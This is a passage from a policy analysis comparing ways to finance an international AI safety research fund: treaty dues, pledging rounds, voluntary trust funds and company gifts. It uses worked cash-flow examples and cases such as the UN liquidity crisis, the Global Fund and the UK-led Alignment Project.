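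CERN also relies on dues fixed by treaty. Its largest contributor, Germany, provides about a fifth of them, close to the US share of UN dues. CERN has had no comparable cash crisis, probably because its members joined to build one laboratory that their own physicists use.

Voluntary funding did worse than dues in the same crisis, though. American cuts to the 2025 budget took about 45 per cent from the two accounts that pay dues to international organisations and UN peacekeeping. They eliminated the account for voluntary contributions to UN bodies, according to Better World Campaign. The United States also still legally owed the unpaid dues and paid part of them the next year, whereas it owed nothing for the voluntary contributions it didn't make.

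This comparison covers one donor in one exceptional year, 2025, when the American government cut its gifts deeply and paid none of its regular-budget dues, not even those Congress had funded. A better measure of volatility would follow many donors over decades and compare the yearly swings in their dues and their gifts. The Congressional Research Service does describe dues as a regular source of income for staff and core programmes, and voluntary commitments as liable to change every year.

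### Long grants on uncertain income

Even a modest shortfall can sharply reduce new grants at a fund that commits money years ahead. Suppose the example fund, with its three-year grants, has no reserve and a member owing 22 per cent of the dues stops paying. Its income falls to $78 million, and it already owes $66.7 million that year on grants from the two years before. The remaining $11.3 million would cover the first instalments on $34 million of new grants, about two thirds less than the usual $100 million.

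The fund could remove this risk by holding the full $100 million that it owes on signed grants at the end of each year, but its members would have to pay an extra year's dues to build that reserve. They would probably agree only to a smaller one. The UN has operated with much smaller reserves. Pew Research Center (2025) found that the UN has drawn on them five times since July 2019 and borrowed a record $607 million from them in 2024. That is about a sixth of its regular budget for a year.

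The UN therefore regularly spends less than its members approve. It has had to hold back cash in every recent year except 2022, according to a United Nations (2025) financial briefing. In 2025 the cash shortage limited spending to 83 per cent of the approved budget, Singapore's delegate told a UN committee on behalf of the South-East Asian states. The 2026 budget was $270 million smaller than the previous one and cut almost 19 per cent of staff posts, according to IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. In May 2026 Catherine Pollard, the UN's head of management, warned that the cash would last only until mid-August.

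UN Secretary-General António Guterres reduced his budget request by a further $40.8 million for 2027. He added that "efficiency alone cannot compensate for an unstable financial foundation", according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026).

A UN rule made the shortage worse. If the organisation spent less than its budget, it had to credit the difference against its members' later dues. This makes sense when the UN saves money, but the rule also applied when it underspent because members had not paid, and members in arrears got the credit too.

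In the example fund's first year, the United States fails to pay its $22 million, so the fund collects and spends $78 million. Under the old UN rule, the fund would treat the missing $22 million as a saving and invoice members for only $78 million the next year. If the United States again paid nothing, the fund would collect 78 per cent of that, or $60.8 million.

| Year of non-payment | Cash collected if the fund credits money it never received | Cash collected if it credits only real savings |
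|---|---|---|
| 1 | $78.0m | $78.0m |
| 2 | $60.8m | $78.0m |
| 3 | $47.5m | $78.0m |
| 4 | $37.0m | $78.0m |

If the members who pay hold a share *s* of the scale, the fund's budget in year *t* under the old rule is its original budget multiplied by *s* to the power *t*. The loss compounds even though the other ten members pay in full. The UN shrank more slowly because it collected some American money and could draw on reserves.

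On 30 June 2026, the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial so that the UN returns unspent money only if it received that money. Chandramouli Ramanathan, the UN's controller, expected to return about $320 million over the next twelve months instead of $1.5 billion, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*. The old rule would have cost the regular budget alone $420 million in January 2027, about 13 per cent of a year's budget, he said in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). He compared the reform to getting a damaged boat to the coast for repair. A new fund could adopt the better rule from the start at no cost.

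### Independence from the payers

In *Money and multilateralism*, the political scientist Erin Graham (2015) argued that an international organisation's funding rules help determine who governs it, which supports the argument that dues protect independence. Members decide together how to spend mandatory contributions, which they all owe, whereas a donor can attach its own conditions to a voluntary contribution. The UN once relied mainly on mandatory contributions but now depends disproportionately on restricted voluntary ones. Graham concluded that this has made the UN "increasingly bilateral", with more of its work resting on arrangements between one donor and one agency.

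The Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026) describes how far-right governments have used voluntary funding to change international organisations since well before the second Trump administration. In a safety fund, the equivalent would be a donor paying for studies of foreign models but not of its own companies' models, which assessed dues would prevent.

A member can still threaten to withhold its dues, as the United States has done for decades. In the late 1990s it owed the UN large sums and was close to losing its vote. Congress passed the Helms-Biden agreement, which tied payment of the debt to reforms, and the UN reduced the share of its regular budget that the United States had to pay (Congressional Research Service, *The United States and United Nations Reform*, 2026).

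The conditions have since multiplied. For 2026 Congress held back 10 per cent of its money for certain UN bodies until the secretary of state reports that they are, among other things, improving audits, protecting whistleblowers and combating bias against Israel. In April 2026 the administration reportedly offered to pay a significant part of its debt if the UN changed its pension system and cut more senior posts. Over the years Congress has also withheld money from particular activities, including those of the Human Rights Council.

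China's late payment of its UN dues may work in a similar way. JURIST attributes it largely to a desire for control over UN business, though motive is hard to prove from payment dates.

Withholding dues can do more damage than a state wants. If the United States objected to one study of an American company's model, it could stop that study only by putting the fund's whole programme at risk. That makes withholding less precise than an earmark and gives a state a reason not to carry out the threat. The fund's managers would still know what annoyed their largest contributor, and they might avoid such projects without being asked.

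A shortage can also fall on sensitive work when no member has made an explicit threat. In December 2025 more than 40 countries complained that the UN's budget cuts had hit its human rights activities disproportionately hard. The example fund could guard against this by deciding in advance how to share out a shortfall, for instance by cutting every new grant by the same percentage. The largest payer's share also matters, because a member that owes 10 per cent of the dues has less leverage than one that owes 22 per cent.

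### Slow treaties and frozen budgets

Assessed dues require a treaty, which can take years to come into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which created the OPCW, opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997, after 65 states had ratified it. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, although Congress can also authorise membership of an international body by ordinary law. Either way, Congress would have to approve the money every year. If ratification took four years, the fund's grants would support research on very different AI systems from those its founders had in mind.

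Changing a treaty is even harder. Amendments to the UN Charter need approval and ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The General Assembly could change the credit rule by resolution because that rule was outside the Charter. A treaty for a safety fund should therefore contain little more than the duty to pay, and leave the scale, payment deadlines and treatment of unspent money to a council of members.

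That council would still have to agree on a budget. UN members usually try to do this by consensus, so a state that opposes an increase has a good chance of blocking it. IDAIS wanted growth, but if members froze the example fund at $100 million and prices rose by 3 per cent a year, the money would buy about a quarter less research after ten years.

Consensus is slow to reach even when nearly everyone agrees. The credit rule lasted 75 years, and Japan's delegate said that the talks to change it took several nights in the basement. Members also bring unrelated disputes to budget meetings. In June 2026 they argued over the financing of the UN force in Lebanon because the text asked Israel to pay for shelling a UN compound in 1996. Delegates to a safety fund could likewise bring disputes over export controls on AI chips into its budget talks.

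A new member would have to join the treaty, and the council would then recalculate the scale. If the budget stayed at $100 million, the new member's dues would lower what the others owe without adding money for research. To increase research funding, the council would have to agree separately to a larger budget.

### Could NAAIMES charge dues?

NAAIMES has no treaty, so it cannot charge dues. Its members have signed statements about cooperation, which create no shared financial obligation and no assembly whose budget votes bind governments. They could agree on a membership fee. If a member didn't pay, the others could exclude it from meetings, but it would have no treaty obligation to pay. This might be enough to fund a small secretariat like the Belmont Forum's, but it would be a weak basis for $100 million a year in grants.

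The network's membership also complicates a scale of dues. The European Union and France are both members, so France would pay once directly and again through the EU budget, while Germany would pay only through the EU. The founders would have to decide whether to bill the EU or its member states.

An existing organisation could host the fund. This would give the fund legal standing, a bank account, auditors and staff contracts without a new treaty. The fund would receive dues only if the host's members voted for them.

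If the UN hosted the fund, the General Assembly could add it to the UN's regular budget. An extra $100 million would raise that budget by about 3 per cent, and every member would owe a share, including $22 million from the United States and $20 million from China. No parliament would have to ratify anything new. But the Assembly has been cutting posts, and the American administration is leaving more than 30 UN bodies. Even if members approved the money, the fund would be exposed to the UN's cash shortage.

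A host could instead charge only the members that want to take part. The European Space Agency does this with its optional programmes, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a separate part of its budget for programmes that only some members want. Eight of the example fund's eleven states belong to the OECD, and the other three, China, Singapore and Kenya, would need a special arrangement to take part. This route looks more realistic than the UN budget because governments with no interest in AI safety research would not have to contribute.

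Any host would also expose the fund to the host's money troubles. Because of missing dues, the OPCW planned to pause its operations in December 2026, including work partly funded by voluntary contributions. The UN has pooled cash across its peacekeeping missions to keep them running. The hosting agreement should put the fund's money in a separate account and forbid the host to borrow from it.

The UN's experience suggests that it would be difficult to start with voluntary money and introduce dues once the fund has proved useful. In *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, Graham explains that earmarked funding is hard to roll back because donors have built it into their routines and use it as a substitute for bilateral aid. She also expects any rebalancing to leave the UN system with less money. If the founders want dues eventually, they should write the date and the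 scale into the first agreement, before donors get used to choosing what they pay for.

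## Replenishment rounds

Governments can also commit several years of funding at once without signing a treaty. In a replenishment, donors meet every three or four years and pledge what they will give to a fund over the next period. Each government chooses its own amount, as it would with a gift, but does so once per period and sees what the others offer. Many of the largest health, development and environment funds work this way.

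### From a needs estimate to cash

A typical round has six steps:

1. Experts estimate how much the fund needs. The Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries meet their duties under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, has a standing technical panel that does this every three years.
2. The fund writes an investment case, which sets out what the money would achieve and names a target. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria asked for $18 billion in its latest round, to save up to 23 million lives, according to Malaria Consortium's *Global Fund’s Replenishment highlights need for diverse sources of funding*.
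3. Donors negotiate who gives how much and what the fund should do with it. At talks on the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, Germany's development minister urged traditional donors to keep up their support and asked emerging economies to take on more, as GEF (2026) records.
4. Ministers announce their pledges at a conference.
5. Each donor signs an agreement with the fund or its trustee, the body that holds the money. Canada's agreement with the Global Fund, worth 918 million Canadian dollars, dates from 30 March 2026, four months after the conference, according to the Government of Canada's *Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria*.
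6. The donor pays in instalments, usually as its parliament votes the money.

The amount can shrink at each step from target to pledge to signed commitment to cash received, so it matters which one a headline refers to. A target is the amount the fund asks for. A pledge is a political commitment and often not binding, as Donor Tracker's *Multilateral Funding Tracker* explains. A signed commitment is firmer, though it may still depend on a later vote in parliament. The fund can pay researchers only with cash it has received.

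CREWS, a small fund for storm and flood warnings in poor countries, lists donors' promises and payments separately in its accounts. By the end of March 2026, its donors had promised $142.35 million and paid $141.54 million (CREWS, 2026), a higher share than larger funds have collected.

### Four recent rounds

The latest rounds of four large funds each fell short of a target or the previous total. Gavi buys vaccines for poorer countries, and the International Development Association (IDA) is the World Bank's arm for low-income countries.

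| Fund and period | Yardstick | Pledged | Change among the largest donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund, 2026–28 | $18bn target | $12.64bn | US: $4.6bn, down from $6bn |
| Gavi, 2026–30 | $11.9bn target | over $9bn | UK: £1.25bn, down from £1.65bn; US: nothing |
| IDA, July 2025 to June 2028 | $120bn sought by African leaders | $100bn, about $24bn of it from donors | US: $3.2bn, down from $3.5bn |
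| GEF, July 2026 to June 2030 | $5.33bn in the previous round | $3.9bn | Not announced with the total |

According to Aidspan, the Global Fund met its target of $14.02 billion in 2019, and in 2022 it raised $15.7 billion of the $18 billion it wanted. In the latest round it raised 70 per cent of its target. Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge* reports that France cut its pledge by 58 per cent. Britain co-hosted the round but gave £150 million less than before.

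The Global Fund's *Pledges and Contributions*, a running account, also shows how much of each promise governments have kept:

| Period | Governments pledged | Governments contributed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–16 | $11.62bn | $10.91bn | 94% |
| 2017–19 | $11.25bn | $10.52bn | 94% |
| 2020–22 | $17.50bn | $16.67bn | 95% |
| 2023–25 | $14.35bn | $10.81bn | 75% |
| 2026–28 | $11.34bn | $2.88bn | 25% |

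A planner could allow for the shortfalls in the first three rows by assuming that about one dollar in twenty will never arrive. The shortfall for 2023–25 is much larger, at $3.5 billion. Some of that money may still arrive, but too late for the work it was supposed to pay for. In mid-2025 the Global Fund cut $1.43 billion from grants that were already running.

In IDA's round, the US pledge stayed unsettled for more than a year. President Biden promised $4 billion in November 2024, and the Trump administration lowered this to $3.2 billion in May 2025, according to the Center for Global Development. Congress authorised the contribution in February 2026, seven months after the funding period began, but the money still depended on later appropriations, according to Counsel Stack's *22 U.S.C. § 284ee*. The US Treasury had asked for $1.07 billion for the first instalment, a third of the total.

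Exchange rates also reduced the dollar value of some pledges. Norway's 5.024 billion kroner would have been worth $496 million at the start of 2024 but was worth $455 million by the December conference, according to ThePrint. A safety fund that pays salaries in a dozen currencies would have the same problem.

IDA can absorb such losses because it lends money and gets it back. Loan repayments and borrowing supplied about three quarters of its $100 billion, and the Center for Global Development thought that more borrowing could make up for the American cut. A research fund gives grants that are not repaid, so an $800 million cut would reduce its budget by the full amount.

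The Biden administration had promised Gavi, the vaccine alliance, at least $1.58 billion, but in June 2025 the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, told its donors that the United States would stop contributing. Devex later reported that Gavi's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, was "very hopeful" that the Americans would return.

### The American limit and the American billion

A 2003 law barred the United States from providing more than 33 per cent of the Global Fund's money, and Congress has renewed the limit several times. Devex puts the American share of the fund's total at exactly 33 per cent. The limit works as a matching device, because the United States can give at most about 49 cents for each dollar from other donors (0.33/0.67). Other governments therefore have a reason to give more, since every extra $100 million from them allows the United States to add up to $49 million.

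The limit can also reduce what the United States pays if other donors give too little. Other donors pledged about $8 billion in the latest round. If the limit applied to that round alone, the United States could legally pay only about $4 billion of its $4.6 billion pledge, and the headline total would include about $600 million that could not be paid. By the same calculation, the United States could not pay about $1.2 billion of its $6 billion pledge in the previous round, which might explain part of the gap in the 2023–25 accounts.

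A safety fund could borrow the cap to reassure a state that will pay only if enough others do. But the capped donor must already want to pay. The cap did not stop the United States from cutting its pledge.

A pledge to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, failed more openly. The United States promised the fund $3 billion in 2014. The Obama administration paid $1 billion, the first Trump administration paid nothing, and the Biden administration paid another $1 billion in 2023. In 2025 the second Trump administration cancelled the rest, along with a later pledge of $3 billion.

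Donors originally announced about $10.3 billion for that first round. The Green Climate Fund's *Status of pledges for the GCF initial resource mobilization (IRM)* (2026) now lists $9.32 billion as announced and $9.31 billion as confirmed. The difference matches the $1 billion that the United States left unpaid. Someone reading only the current table would conclude that donors had kept almost every promise, so a fair test of pledges has to start from the total announced on the day of the conference.

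### The Multilateral Fund

Members of the Montreal Protocol set up the Multilateral Fund in 1990. Unlike in the other funds' rounds, governments negotiate a single total for three years, not their individual pledges. Developed countries then contribute the new money in proportion to their UN dues, with no share above 22 per cent. A donor may spend up to a fifth of its share on its own projects in developing countries.

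In November 2025 the members commissioned a study of what the fund would need in 2027–29. The resulting *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), by the Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), put the need at between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

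The donors objected to the panel's estimates in July. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted estimates based on how much refrigerant gas countries use, not on the maximum the treaty allows. The panel conceded that it had been optimistic to assume that 19 developing countries would ratify the latest amendment. The United States called the panel's scenarios "maximalist". China, Indonesia, Lebanon and Türkiye, none of which has to pay into the fund, asked for a total that matched the panel's figures.

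The panel revised its estimate to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). After overnight talks in Kigali, the members settled on $695 million early on 7 November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, describes this as $360 million in new contributions and $335 million carried over from earlier years. The total is a little over half the low end of the panel's estimate and 28 per cent below the record $965 million for 2024–26. Many delegates said it did not reflect what countries would need, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

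Members have paid much more reliably than the negotiations would suggest. Over its first three decades the fund collected well over 90% of what members had agreed to pay, and former Soviet states owed much of the rest. The recent complaint is about unspent money. The $335 million carried over equals more than a third of the previous round's total, and New Zealand and the United States blamed the surplus on inflated estimates. Part of the cut therefore reflects slow spending, which would also matter to a safety fund that took two years to issue its first grants.

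The fixed formula reduces what a donor saves by giving less. A government that cuts a voluntary pledge by $1 saves the whole dollar, but under the formula a country with a 22 per cent share saves only 22 cents for each dollar it negotiates off the total, while the fund loses the full dollar. Each dollar that country adds brings $3.55 from the others, compared with about $2 under the American limit at the Global Fund. In the invented example of four states, none would pay the full $10 million for research worth $4 million to it, but each would pay a quarter of the cost.

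The weak point of a replenishment round is the vote on the total. Members normally decide by consensus, so the government that wants to spend least has the strongest position. Governments that receive money and pay nothing also have an incentive to ask for more, which makes donors suspicious of the estimates. The example fund could reduce that suspicion by charging all eleven members something, even if Kenya paid very little.

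At $120 million a year in new money, the Multilateral Fund is close to the example fund in size, but its needs are easier to estimate than a safety fund's would be. The treaty sets which gases countries must phase out and by when, so the panel can work out the cost of each step. Nobody has agreed a timetable for making AI systems safe, so a needs estimate for the field would rest on judgements about which research is worth doing.

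### A pledge that arrives a year late

Suppose the example fund has been running for several years and holds a round for $300 million over three years. One donor pledges 30 per cent, or $90 million, in three instalments of $30 million, and pays each a year late. Everyone else pays on time. The fund has no reserve and, as before, owes $66.7 million in the first year on earlier grants. It can sign new three-year grants worth three times the cash left after it pays what it owes.

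| Year | Cash received | Due on earlier grants | Left for first instalments | New grants it can sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70.0m | $66.7m | $3.3m | $10m |
| 2 | $100.0m | $36.7m | $63.3m | $190m |
| 3 | $100.0m | $66.7m | $33.3m | $100m |

Over the three years, the fund signs $300 million of grants, as planned. But it almost closes in the first year and then has to find nearly twice the usual number of good proposals in the second. If the donor pays a year late in the next round too, new grants fall back to $10 million in the fourth year and the cycle repeats, even though the donor is never more than one year behind.

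A one-off sum of $30 million would eliminate the swings. The fund could also borrow the money, which at 5 per cent interest would cost $1.5 million a year for as long as the donor stayed behind. That is cheap compared with losing $90 million of new grants in year 1. However, lenders would want a signed agreement, and a conference pledge would probably not be enough.

The delay would have little effect on a new fund, which would collect $70 million in its first year and owe only $33.3 million on its first grants. This is a good reason to ask donors for full instalments from the start, even though the fund could not spend them all at once.

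### Research on a three-year clock

The late pledge would hurt laboratories more than the totals suggest. A team that hoped to hire in year 1 would find almost no money, and its best candidates would take jobs at AI companies long before the large call in year 2.

Even when every donor pays on time, a three-year grant signed in the final year of a period runs two years into the next, for which donors have pledged nothing. The Multilateral Fund's panel counts money already committed to approved national plans as part of the next period's need, so donors see those commitments before they settle a total. This is better than shortening grants from three years to two and then one as the period ends. Shorter grants would protect the fund's accounts, but few people would start a doctorate on one year of funding, and most good teams would wait for the next round.

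Each round also takes time. The GEF's latest round took eighteen months to negotiate, according to IISD, and covers four years. The Multilateral Fund took about twelve months from commissioning the study to agreeing the total. If a safety fund took as long as the GEF but used three-year periods, its managers would spend half of each period negotiating the next budget.

Donors use replenishment negotiations to get things they want. i-Base's *Global Fund announces $11.3 billion in pledges for 8th round of funding* notes that one donor reserved part of its money for technical assistance to Global Fund programmes. Third World Network reports that, during preparations for the Green Climate Fund's next round, developing-country board members complained that the secretariat had put substantive policy, including plans to widen the group of contributors, into what should have been a procedural decision.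 According to a news report reposted by Little Bunker (2026), Congress raised its contribution to the GEF after the facility turned towards non-climate work in line with US Treasury guidance.

A donor to a safety fund could ask before each round for less work on a particular company's models, and would not need to do so in writing. But it could ask only once every three years, while a donor that gives annually could ask every year. Annual fundraising may not bring in more money either. The Adaptation Fund, another climate fund, raises money every year and received $134.93 million in pledges at the 2025 climate summit against a target of $300 million, according to IIED's *Putting pledges into practice*.

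AI also changes a lot in three years. The Multilateral Fund's panel published its estimate in May 2026, and the money must last until December 2029. A safety fund on the same calendar would end the period with a plan more than three years old. The safety institutes' joint tests moved from word problems to agents within about a year.

Donors could agree on total funding for three years and leave the choice of topics to yearly calls for proposals. The investment case would then have to describe broad aims, which finance ministries would find less concrete than an estimate of lives saved. Ministries may insist on more detail, but the fund should resist naming individual projects. It could also let governments join or raise their pledges between rounds, so that it could raise more money after a serious incident without waiting for the next conference.

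## Voluntary trust funds, earmarks and company money

To set up a voluntary trust fund, a trustee, such as a UN agency, a development bank or a charity, opens an account for a stated purpose, and donors choose how much to give and when. This requires no treaty or pledging conference. Each donor signs an agreement with the trustee on the amount, the purpose and the reports it wants in return. Companies and philanthropists can give alongside governments, as they already do in AI safety.

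Governments like trust funds because they are quick and leave the donor in control. A ministry can usually pay from a budget it already has, without asking parliament to ratify anything, and it can stop when its priorities change. It can also earmark the money, restricting it to a purpose, a project or a country.

### How earmarks change a fund

Suppose Japan offers the example fund $10 million. Its conditions could range from none at all to a complete instruction:

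| Japan's condition | What the fund still decides |
|---|---|
| None | Topics, projects and researchers |
| Research on testing AI agents | Projects and researchers |
| One call for proposals, on testing agents in Asian languages | Which proposals win |
| The same call, but only for teams at Japanese universities | Which Japanese proposals win |
| One named project at one named university | Almost nothing |

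A loose earmark, which ties money to a theme, distorts a fund's programme only when donors tie more money to that theme than the fund would have spent on it anyway. Suppose the fund plans to spend $50 million a year on test methods, $30 million on alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend) and $20 million on verification. If donors tie $20 million to test methods, the fund spends it on work it had already planned and uses its unrestricted money for the rest of the plan. If they tie $70 million to test methods, only $30 million remains for the other two topics. In the planned proportions, alignment would get $18 million and verification $12 million.

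A gift earmarked for a named project is different, because the fund can't absorb it into its own plans unless it would have chosen that project anyway. Enough such gifts would reduce the fund to passing money to projects its donors had picked, much as Graham found at the UN.

Earmarks also cost money to manage. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, found that World Bank projects with a larger earmarked share cost more to supervise and performed worse, which they attribute to the extra reporting. They used a statistical method meant to separate the effect of the earmark from the kind of project that attracts it, since donors may pick unusually difficult projects. The effect might be smaller for research grants, which need less supervision than building a road or a hospital.

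Donors don't always pay for this extra work. The UN Secretariat's standard charge for running voluntary contributions is 13 per cent, but the European Union normally pays 7 per cent. Suppose the example fund costs 12 per cent to run, and donors of $70 million in earmarked money pay only 7 per cent. The missing $3.5 million has to come out of the $30 million in unrestricted money, which also has to cover its own running costs of $3.6 million. Unrestricted donors would lose nearly a quarter of their gift to administration, which gives them a good reason to start earmarking too.

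The trust fund of the IPCC, the UN panel that assesses climate science, has much less to pay for than an AI safety fund would. The World Meteorological Organization holds the money, which pays mainly for meetings, travel and a secretariat. The scientists' employers cover their salaries, which would be a safety fund's largest expense.

### The money already on offer

Four schemes have offered joint or coordinated money for AI safety or something close to it.

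| Scheme | Who gives | Who holds the money | Who chooses projects | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (2025) | Governments, companies and philanthropists | UK AISI runs the grants | An expert panel, then the funders | Over £27m awarded to about 60 projects |
| AI Safety Fund (2023) | AI companies and philanthropists | Meridian Institute, then an industry body | Unclear | Two rounds of grants from a fund of more than $10m |
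| Network pledges (November 2024) | Three governments, two foundations and the AI Safety Fund | Each giver | Each giver | More than $11m promised; total paid unknown |
| Quad plan (October 2026) | United States, India, Japan and Australia | Not announced | Not announced | More than $85m offered |

Only the Alignment Project resembles the example fund. Several governments support it, and it uses an open call and expert review to award grants to researchers in more than one country.

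### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Project on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15 million. Canada's safety institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funders were among the first backers. By February 2026 Australia's safety institute, OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined and the total had reached £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The extra £12 million took less than seven months to raise. In that time a treaty would barely have got past drafting, and the GEF's donors would have been less than halfway through their talks.

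Researchers from 466 institutions in 42 countries sent in more than 800 applications. Reviewers cut these to 101 by scoring relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Each shortlisted team worked with a "research sponsor" from the Project to improve its plan and budget. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the final versions, 60 of which won.

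About one applicant in thirteen therefore got a grant, and the average grant was about £450,000. At that average, funding the whole shortlist would have cost about £45 million, £18 million more than the Project had. Some of the 41 shortlisted proposals it rejected were presumably weak, but a larger fund could probably find enough good work to support.

The winners came from only eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about what one would expect from a fund with no fair-return rule. Backers accepted it in a scheme they could leave at any time, but governments that owed dues every year might be less willing to.

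The Project seems to be only partly pooled. It is unclear whether all the backers pay into one account or some pay researchers directly. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, written for the 2025 round, lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decision. Companies that apply for grants must also accept additional terms set by the funders. Under these rules, a funder could favour its own topics without formally earmarking its money.

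The Project normally pays researchers a month in arrears, once they have reported on agreed milestones. This protects the funders from paying for work that nobody did. But a small institute in Nairobi would have to find a month's salaries before the first payment arrived. The Project can pay in advance in exceptional cases, and a global fund would probably have to do so routinely for its poorer grantees.

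The larger problem is that no donor had committed money beyond the first round. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round that summer. The Project's website later listed applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* adds that the institute expects to run other academic grant schemes. Researchers who had missed the first round, or had planned to hire with money from the second, had no claim on anybody.

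In October 2026 the government allocated the institute itself £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That is more than four times what the Alignment Project had raised, but the money is British and under British control. Pooling allowed the Alignment Project to offer larger grants, at least for one round. It offered up to £1 million a project, while the institute's older Challenge Fund, described in the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, is open to researchers worldwide but pays at most £200,000.

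### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is older and has no government donors. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn also contributed. The companies and these donors together raised more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

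At first the Meridian Institute, an American non-profit, ran the fund. That put a separate organisation between the companies and the researchers, some of whom would study the companies' models. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since. The fund has completed two rounds of grants and will spend its remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent obstacles in safety and security research. The Forum does not give a total for spending so far.

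The fund lost its main protection against its donors because a small charity shut down. The companies do not seem to have planned this, and the Forum may well run the fund fairly. But a trust fund's founding agreement should name a successor to the trustee, or at least bar any body the donors control from taking over.

### What became of the 2024 pledges

When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco, its members announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, sound and video). The research was meant to reduce harms such as fraud, impersonation and sexual images made without consent. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, lists the six sources of the money.

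| Giver | One year's money | Full pledge |
|---|---|---|
| USAID, the American aid agency | $3.80m | $3.80m |
| CSIRO, Australia's national science agency | $1.42m | $1.42m a year, no end date given |
| South Korea | $1.80m | $7.20m over four years |
| Knight Foundation | $3.00m | $3.00m |
| AI Safety Fund | $1.00m | $1.00m |
| Omidyar Network | $0.25m | $0.25m |
| Total | $11.27m | $16.67m, with one year from Australia |

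The headline figure adds up only if it counts one year of the Australian and Korean money. It also counts all of USAID's $3.8 million, which covered capacity building and the use of AI in the agency's partner countries as well as research on synthetic content.

There was no common fund. Australia's money went through its own science agency and South Korea's through its own safety institute. This was closer to task sharing than to a trust fund, because the two governments were funding national programmes on a shared agenda.

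USAID pledged $3.8 million for the financial year that ended in September 2025, the largest pledge for a single year. In March 2025 the new administration cancelled more than four fifths of USAID's programmes, and by July it had closed the agency as an independent body. USAID may have paid some of the money before then, but its pledge is the least likely of the six to have been paid in full.

The other commitments are harder to trace. Only South Korea's had a fixed term of several years. The AI Safety Fund announced new grantees in December 2025, but the Forum's summary does not connect them to the $1 million. NIST last updated its fact sheet in February 2025, when most of the money had only been promised. The six donors had no trustee, so nobody was responsible for adding up what arrived. A trustee would have published receipts, as CREWS does for its donors.

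### The Quad's $85 million

On 31 October 2026 the foreign ministers of the Quad countries (the United States, India, Japan and Australia) said they were ready to provide more than $85 million in technical and financial support for access to trusted AI in the Indo-Pacific. Part of it would go through a new Quad SI Accelerator. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which a footnote to their statement defines, for India, Japan and Australia, as artificial intelligence.

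The ministers did not announce how much each country would give or how they would allocate the money, according to The Tribune's *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans*. The plan would help countries obtain technology from suppliers that the four governments trust. It is not a research fund, and safety research would be at most a small part of it.

Even so, the sum is close to the example fund's annual budget, and it includes American money at a time when the United States is leaving UN bodies. The current administration evidently will join a voluntary scheme with a few partners when it also helps spread American technology. It has shown no similar interest in a shared fund for research that might find fault with that technology.

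### OpenAI's gift and its terms

OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is the clearest test of whether a company can pay for independent research. It gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) in February 2026. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that also backs the Project, helps to administer the grant. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and only increases the number of already vetted projects that the Project can support.

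This is more credible because reviewers had assessed the proposals before OpenAI's gift became public, so the company was paying for projects further down an existing list. At the average grant, £5.6 million would cover about twelve of the 60 projects.

But the assurance comes from the donor, and it applies to the round then under way. The 2025 guidance, written before OpenAI joined, gave every funder the right to score applications, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already funders. Whether any company used that right is not public. If one did, it would have seen unpublished research ideas, perhaps including plans to break the safeguards on its own models.

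OpenAI provided about 21 per cent of the total, close to the American share of UN dues, and the Project's managers may be as wary of annoying it as UN officials are of annoying the United States. But unlike the United States, which is legally required to pay its dues, OpenAI has no obligation to give the Project anything after this grant.

Companies have a second source of influence in their control over access to their models, which neither dues nor levies would remove. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over their models and depends on their goodwill. A company that disliked a project could therefore keep paying its share but refuse access to the model under study.

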